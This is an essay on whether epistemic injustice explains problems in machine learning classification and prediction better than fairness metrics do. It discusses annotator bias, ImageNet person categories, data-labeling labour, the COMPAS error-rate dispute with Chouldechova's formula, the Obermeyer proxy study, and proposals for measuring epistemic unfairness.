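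Annotators seem to bring stereotypes to their work. In *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, Haliburton and colleagues had 98 participants label pictures of people of different ethnicities and sexes. The participants' stereotypes influenced their decisions, and the labels varied with the labeler's demographics. An experiment of this size cannot settle how much of the bias survives in a model trained on millions of labels from a mixed workforce, where opposite biases might partly cancel out. Outsiders often could not check, because published work tends to be vague about who did the labeling. VentureBeat's *Data labeling for AI research is highly inconsistent, study finds* reports on a survey of papers that used human-labeled data. A plurality of those papers gave no information about the labelers.

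Stereotypes can enter a dataset even when annotators have no list of categories and describe pictures in their own words. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, looked at captions written this way and found that crowdworkers mentioned a baby's race or ethnicity far more often when the baby was not white. No designer had told them to treat white as the default, but a taxonomy built from their captions would still include "baby" and "black baby" as categories.

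### Categories that nobody named

Software can also find groups in data without being given categories or labels. Suppose a bank uses a program to group its customers by postcode, spending and browsing. In a segregated city, some of the groups will probably follow racial lines because postcode correlates with race there, and the bank may then treat the groups differently. A stereotype can enter when an analyst looks at a group and decides what sort of people are in it.

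This case is closer to Fricker's original gap than anything in ImageNet. Members of group seven have no word for what they have in common, and probably don't know that the group exists. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* adds that personalization leads to "epistemic fragmentation". If customers see only the offers and refusals meant for them, they have little chance to compare experiences as Carmita Wood's group did. The argument supports Hull's charge of hermeneutical injustice, but it relies on isolation and secrecy and would apply even if the twelve groups contained no stereotypes.

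### The people who do the labeling

The victims discussed so far are the people a system classifies, and Hull's abstract is about them. The annotators implied by his title are a separate group, and in the abstract Hull does not claim that anyone wrongs them as knowers.

Mollema does make that accusation in his taxonomy, which includes "epistemic labor invalidation", or devaluing someone's intellectual work or hiding how much of it they did. His example from AI is the data labeling that companies outsource to poorer countries. Labelers use judgement to decide which concept an image falls under, or whether an answer is true and clear. The finished product depends on that judgement, but the workers get no credit for it.

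Annotators' pay is often low even in rich countries. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 American data workers. Median pay was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which would come to about $22,620 a year. People who answer a union's survey may be unhappier than most. Low pay is primarily an economic wrong, and a company that paid its annotators well could still wrong them epistemically by ignoring everything they noticed.

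Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) found evidence that data workers are ignored. *The Problems with Proxies*, their study of 52 people who commission data work on platforms such as Mechanical Turk, reports that these clients often held naive ideas about who the workers were and what they could do, and screened them with improvised tests that did not respect their expertise. The workers know the data more closely than anyone, yet they are usually absent from discussions of its flaws.

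The two wrongs are connected but distinct. A worker who has to find kleptomaniacs among holiday photographs is in a good position to see that the category is absurd, but a form that accepts only yes or no gives her nowhere to say so. Listening to her might have protected the woman on the beach towel from that label. Listening to annotators would not always help, because those in Haliburton's experiment had stereotypes of their own. An annotator's knowledge of a task's faults deserves more trust than her assumptions about strangers' faces.

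### When better concepts already exist

Critics of Hull's second claim can object that he has identified the wrong kind of injustice. The people whom bad taxonomies misdescribe often have good concepts of their own, and if the builders refuse to use those concepts, the wrong is what Dotson calls contributory injustice.

The Library of Congress used to file books on gay and lesbian subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes". According to Crawford and Paglen, it changed the heading in 1972, after a sustained campaign by the American Library Association's Task Force on Gay Liberation. The campaigners already had words for themselves, so the library was at fault for refusing to change the heading once it knew of their objections.

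ImageNet is harder to classify. Its creators adopted WordNet's nouns wholesale and had probably never looked closely at most of the 2,833 kinds of person. They were careless, but without the wilfulness that Mollema sees in contributory injustice. When critics complained, the team removed categories. Hermeneutical injustice fits better, since on Fricker's account it doesn't require a deliberate refusal. Hull's label can therefore stand in many cases despite the objection, but it should change once the builders have heard a better concept and rejected it.

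The choice of label affects the remedy. If a society lacks a concept, somebody has to invent one, which may take years and require a consciousness-raising group. If the concept already exists, the builders can learn it from the people concerned and use it.

Even people who are willing to use it may find it difficult. In *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare*, Hardalupas argues that AI systems leave institutions stuck in fixed frameworks for understanding the world, so that a health service becomes less able to consider other ways of understanding what patients go through. A doctor can learn a new concept from a patient during an appointment, but a classifier with a fixed list of categories needs new labels and retraining, and until then every hospital that uses it shares the old list. That machine learning makes categories harder to change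 may be the best reason to think it adds something to ordinary human stereotyping. Hardalupas classes the result as contributory injustice, though by this stage the refusal may not be any particular person's.

### Structures without culprits

In the first chapter of *Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker borrows an example from Foucault, in which doctors and lawyers came to categorize certain criminals as "delinquents". Fricker treats this as power that operates through a whole social system, with no particular person exercising it. ImageNet's category "debtor" has a similar history. Lexicographers recorded a word, engineers wanted nouns and workers answered the question they were given, so the category could arise without anyone intending to say what debtors look like. Hull's later work on Foucault takes up injustices of this impersonal kind.

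In his 2022 blog post, Hull says Fricker backs away from Foucault because Foucault's historicism seems to leave no basis for calling anything unjust, a criticism Hull considers fairly standard. Fricker wanted a tool for "everyday lived experience of injustice" that did not rely on Marxist-style claims that an oppressed class is well placed to know the truth. Hull's "Structures and Subjects" (2024) argues that she does not quite succeed. Its abstract on PhilPeople states that her account comes very close to the standpoint theories she tries to avoid, which hold that people's social position gives them better knowledge of how their society works. Hull favours Foucault's advice to begin with structures instead of subjects.

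In machine learning, following this advice would mean studying how a category got into a system and what keeps it there, before looking for someone who lacks a concept or a listener who refuses one. Hull's second claim would then be easier to defend. It would matter less whether ImageNet's creators were ignorant, careless or wilful, because the injustice would lie in an arrangement that turns dictionary entries into judgements about faces.

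It is unclear whether Hull can take this much from Foucault and keep Fricker's vocabulary. *Reason Versus Power* (2022) argues that the two have incompatible premises. Fricker thinks that reason and power can be neatly separated, and Foucault does not. Hull's second claim then has the same problem as his first, because "stereotype", like "inaccurate", normally implies that there is something about people to get wrong. Hull might reply that a taxonomy can be unjust because of what it does to people, whether or not a true one could replace it. But he would then need to explain why the injustice is epistemic, since many harmful arrangements have nothing to do with knowledge.

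Language models raise the same issues but have no list of categories to inspect. Developers commonly train them on human ratings, in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred sort more likely. Hull's *LLM, Inc* (2024), one of a series of blog posts, explores the "implicit normativity" of such models, meaning the standards they carry without anyone stating them. It connects this to the philosopher Jacques Derrida's idea that a piece of language must be repeatable and intelligible in indefinitely many other contexts. Whose standards a model carries depends partly on what the ratings are for. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, annotators who supply independent evidence about some moral or social fact, and annotators whose judgements have their own authority. Annotators who are there only to extend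 the designers' views have no standing to correct them, so such a rating scheme could pass on the designers' stereotypes however many people took part. Mollema fears a larger loss, "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which models that present a mostly Western outlook as neutral may gradually erode other cultures' ways of making sense of the world. This prediction is about whole societies, so it is much harder to check than the label "kleptomaniac" on a picture of a woman on a beach towel.

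## Whether epistemic injustice explains more than unfairness

Hull's third claim is that epistemic injustice "better explains what is going wrong" in these systems than procedural unfairness does. The strength of this claim depends on what "procedural" means, which his abstract doesn't define. In 1980, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal listed six criteria for a fair procedure: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias and correctability. A tool that predicts arrests but is presented as measuring dangerousness fails on accuracy. Correctability was missing for a patient like Kathryn, who could not dispute her opioid score. If Hull means procedural unfairness in Leventhal's sense, it already covers much of what he complains about.

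Some writers use a broader idea of unfairness. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann and her co-author argue that relying on algorithms amid structural injustice is procedurally unjust, because algorithms lack a nuanced enough model of which cases are relevantly similar. This is very nearly Hull's complaint about taxonomies, but they treat it as a kind of unfairness, the concept he wants to replace.

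Hull more likely means something narrower, which Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls "formal algorithmic fairness". In this approach, researchers take one decision point in isolation and ask whether an algorithm treats groups alike by some mathematical standard. "Procedural" is an odd name for it because, as Movva (2021) points out in *Fairness Deconstructed*, such standards depend only on a system's inputs and outputs, whereas people usually judge a procedure by how it reaches its result. But the narrow approach dominated the field's best-known dispute, so it is reasonable to argue against it first.

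### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe's COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the two years after scoring. It counted a new arrest as reoffending and any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, as its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black people and 23% of white people had scored above 4. Among those with a new arrest, COMPAS had rated 28% of Black people and 48% of white people as low risk.

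Northpointe replied that a flag predicted rearrest about equally well for both races. Police rearrested 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and Northpointe's standard, equal PPV, is called predictive parity. ProPublica's standard, equal error rates, is called error rate balance.

Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why an imperfect tool cannot meet both standards when the groups' recorded rates differ. Let *p* be the share of a group with a new arrest, and let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of those people whom the tool flags. In a group of *N* people, the tool makes TPR × *p* × *N* correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people with no new arrest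 gives

false positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.6 in two groups, but the recorded rates are 50% and 20%. The false positive rate is then 1 × ⅔ × 0.6 = 40% in the first group and ¼ × ⅔ × 0.6 = 10% in the second, even if nobody treats the groups differently.

In Broward County, the recorded rearrest rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. By the formula, that difference alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were rearrested (72%, against 52% for white defendants).

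Every term in the formula comes from arrest records. If police miss more of the crimes that white people commit, *p*, PPV, TPR and the false positive rate are all wrong as measures of crime, but the error doesn't show up in the arithmetic. The invented model that predicted arrests perfectly would have a false positive rate of zero and a PPV of 100% in both groups. It would pass both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's while rating one group twice as risky as the other for the same behaviour. A third standard, statistical parity, requires only that the tool flag the same share of each group. It doesn't use arrest records, so it can't expose a fault in them either.

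Auditors do find some faults in outcome data. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's dataset contained too many reoffenders, and applying a consistent cutoff date lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also changes the predictive values but hardly affects the false positive rates, which depend only on the people who did not reoffend. Anyone who compared the dates could find this mistake in how the records were assembled, but comparing dates cannot reveal a crime that police never recorded.

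The same limit applies to categories. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Closing that gap would help the misclassified women. But an error in this test means that a program's answer differs from the label, and every label is either "male" or "female", so equal error rates would not justify having only those two categories.

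### Fairness researchers and bad targets

A critic can accept all of this and reply that Hull has refuted only a narrow measure of fairness, not fairness itself. Fairness researchers have studied bad labels for years. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) examine several problems with target variables, including ordinary measurement error and "selective labels", which arise because a record shows only what followed the action that somebody took. For example, a court that detains a defendant never learns whether he would have come back to court. Hull's abstract doesn't mention this fault in pretrial targets, which would remain even if police treated everyone alike.

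This kind of research also uncovered the most famous case of a bad proxy. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that software hospitals used to choose patients for extra care gave Black patients lower priority than equally sick white patients. Its builders had used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need, but the health system spent less on Black patients who were just as ill. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both races, so an audit of those predictions would have found little wrong. Obermeyer's team found the fault by comparing the scores with records of the patients' illnesses.

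This is almost exactly Hull's diagnosis of target variables, and the team reached it without any theory of how people are wronged as knowers. The study also limits the argument from COMPAS, since it shows that auditors can use a fairness criterion to expose a bad label, but only if they have a better label to compute the criterion from.

Hull does speak of the "more common" focus, and he may be right about common practice. Ghani, Rodolfa and colleagues complain that work on bias is often reduced in practice to enforcing an arbitrarily chosen metric, even though recent research calls for examining the many design choices behind a model. A company that checks only its error rates is open to Hull's criticism. The criticism doesn't apply to Green, who wants to keep the word "fairness" and widen it to include the social hierarchies that shape people before a decision and the harm that follows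 an unfavourable one.

### What the epistemic account adds

One advantage of Hull's approach is that it explains what is wrong with equalizing error rates by making more errors. Northpointe could have met ProPublica's standard for false positives by wrongly flagging more white defendants, until their rate also reached 45%. Black defendants would have been believed no more than before. Fricker judges how much credibility a person is due by the evidence, not by how much others receive, so on the epistemic account the injustice would remain. Defenders of fairness can also reject this remedy, because it hurts some people and helps nobody, but unlike Hull, they need a further principle to do so.

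Individual cases also fit his approach better than group statistics do. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Jackie Kay, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Shakir Mohamed recount a case from Symons and Alvarado's article, in which a prisoner was wrongly denied parole because of COMPAS. He gave the people supervising his case evidence in his favour but stayed in prison. An audit of error rates would probably have missed him, since nobody could observe whether he would have reoffended if released. Unlike the defendants in Hull's pretrial example, he spoke to officials who heard him but did not believe him. However, Symons and Alvarado blame the tool's opacity, which a better target variable would not have fixed. It is also an open question whether prejudice played any part in the officials' response.

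It is harder to show that the epistemic wrong is the main one. Suppose a court responded to high scores by offering people a lift to their hearings instead of jailing them. Most of the harm would disappear. Green's approach explains why, since one of its two strategies is to reduce the harm that follows an unfavourable judgement. On Hull's account, the court might still be giving too little credence to a defendant's promise to attend. That may be a wrong, but it is much less serious than weeks in a cell. For pretrial detention, the epistemic account seems to identify something that fairness statistics leave out, but it doesn't seem to explain most of what makes the practice bad.

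Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *An Epistemic Lens on Algorithmic Fairness*, make a case parallel to Hull's but classify the harms differently. They use an existing distinction between allocative harms, in which a system withholds a resource or opportunity, and representational harms, in which it reinforces a group's subordinate standing. One of their examples of representational harm is translation software that changed "she is a doctor" to "he is a doctor" when translating it into a gender-neutral language and back, although nobody lost a job or a loan as a result. Edenberg and Wood argue that epistemic injustice explains the root of such harms, because prejudice has shaped the frameworks through which people interpret one another. They treat allocative harms mainly as distributive injustice, though they think prejudice underlies both kinds of harm.

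If that division is right, Hull's explanation works better for face categories than for pretrial scores, because detention is clearly an allocative harm. A fairness auditor could count how often the translator changes a doctor's sex, but the count would not explain why a wrong pronoun matters more than a wrong preposition.

### Past injustice as a rival explanation

Some philosophers think the central problem is what a decision does with past injustices, rather than error rates or epistemic injustice. Hellman (2023), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that we have a reason not to do something if it will compound a prior injustice. Past injustice can get into data in two ways. It can make the data inaccurate, as when police record one group's crimes more fully than another's. It can also cause real differences in health, wealth or skills, in which case even accurate data will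 carry the injustice forward.

Hull's first claim and Hellman's principle each cover cases that the other misses. Hull's claim does not apply to the second case. If decades of segregation have raised the crime rate in a neighbourhood and arrests measure that rate correctly, the proxy is accurate, and a judge who relies on it need not be giving anyone less credibility than the evidence supports. Hellman can still object that the judge is compounding an earlier injustice. Her principle may not apply to some of the patients whom an opioid score wrongly flags because they are very ill. Illness is often nobody's fault, so there may be no earlier injustice to compound, but a doctor who believes the score over the patient may still wrong her as a knower.

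Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, think Hellman's principle covers too much. They imagine two algorithms that direct police patrols. One uses historical crime data. The other waits until someone reports a violent crime, then scans footage from cameras spread evenly across the city. Where past injustice has concentrated crime in minority neighbourhoods, both will send more patrols there, and innocent residents will suffer more unnecessary stops. Both therefore compound injustice, but the camera-based one seems less unfair.

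Their explanation is a counterfactual test. They identify the mechanism that makes a piece of evidence informative about the outcome, then ask whether the evidence would still be informative in a nearby world without the relevant injustice. Camera footage passes because it would still show who was at the scene. Past crime locations mostly fail because they would stop predicting future ones, except in places such as busy stations, where crowds attract pickpockets in any society. Evidence that fails the test calls for more caution when officials use it to punish or restrain people, but the failure can also be an extra reason to use it for support, such as better street lighting.

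The test counts against COMPAS's use of prior arrests, home address and employment status, because their predictive value depends largely on structural disadvantage. A credible threat the defendant made during the offence would pass. Loi and colleagues admit that nobody can observe a world without segregation, but they think we can often be reasonably confident about it.

The test requires neither a speaker nor a prejudiced listener, so it avoids the main difficulty in Hull's account of pretrial tools. But it examines only the evidence a system uses, not the outcome the system is trained to predict. A builder could restrict a tool to inputs that pass the test, such as threats and statements about fleeing, and still train it to predict arrests. Uneven policing would then affect the tool through the arrest data, which is where Hull looks for it. The test also adds little about physiognomic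 systems. A face is not good evidence of theft in the actual world, so we don't need to ask whether it would be in a more just one. Hull's discussion of stereotypes at least begins to explain why calling a stranger a kleptomaniac is insulting as well as useless.

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, propose another standard, which applies to predictions themselves, apart from the decisions people make with them. As Loi and colleagues report, a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. A gap in performance matters more when the background injustice is worse. This standard is more demanding than equal error rates, but it will mislead builders in the same way if they measure performance against a bad target.

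### Measuring and proving epistemic injustice

Error rates have one clear advantage over all these philosophical accounts, which is that journalists with a public records request could calculate them. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* tries to give epistemic injustice something similar. Its authors, Camilla Quaresmini, Lisa Piccinin and Valentina Breschi, list Hull's article among discussions that "often remain highly abstract". They represent each kind of epistemic injustice as a gap between an ideal condition and an actual one,

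Δ = |*I*\* − *I*|.

For testimonial injustice, *I*\* is how reliable a speaker is and *I* is how much credibility the speaker gets. They then use economists' measures of income inequality, such as the Gini index, to describe how unevenly credibility, attention or some other epistemic good is spread.

They test this on a simulated platform with 100 users in two equal groups. In one version the platform repeatedly boosts the influence of one group, and in another it boosts a random half of the users. The random boost made attention more unequal overall, but only the group boost substantially increased the separation between the groups, which matters if the concern is identity prejudice. A single index would have ranked the two policies misleadingly. They also apply the indices to users' opinions, where it is less clear what the indices measure, since an opinion is not a good that someone can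 have too little of.

The bigger difficulty is that equal credibility may not be deserved. Suppose two honest witnesses are right 90% of the time and two unreliable ones are right 30% of the time. If a court gives all four a credibility of 0.6, the Gini index is zero, which indicates perfect equality, even though the court underrates both honest witnesses. The gap formula would detect this, but using it requires already knowing how reliable each witness is. It also doesn't show whether prejudice caused the gap. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture the whole wrong, and that a poorly chosen proxy could hide the harm it is meant to detect. Hull's objection to arrest records therefore applies to any attempt to quantify his own theory.

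Any such measure also depends on the kind of injustice. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed's hermeneutical reading of Hull's COMPAS case suggests that a court should change the categories, while the testimonial reading in Hull's abstract suggests changing the target or listening to defendants.

Hummel requires evidence of prejudice, which makes Hull's explanation harder to establish than a charge of unequal error rates. Hummel adds that proving an epistemic injustice would not settle whether to stop using a system, because other considerations can outweigh the injustice. In medicine, one such consideration might be better care. Similarly, a pretrial score could wrongly discount some defendants' word but keep many harmless people out of jail. This is a realistic possibility, since New York's tool usually recommends release.

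Hummel also sees a danger in his own demand. People with fibromyalgia have symptoms that persist when established tests find nothing. If researchers accept only those tests as evidence, they will decide against the patients before hearing them, which could itself be an epistemic injustice. Hummel answers that researchers cannot do without evidence, but should treat their standards for it as provisional and keep them open to unfamiliar perspectives.
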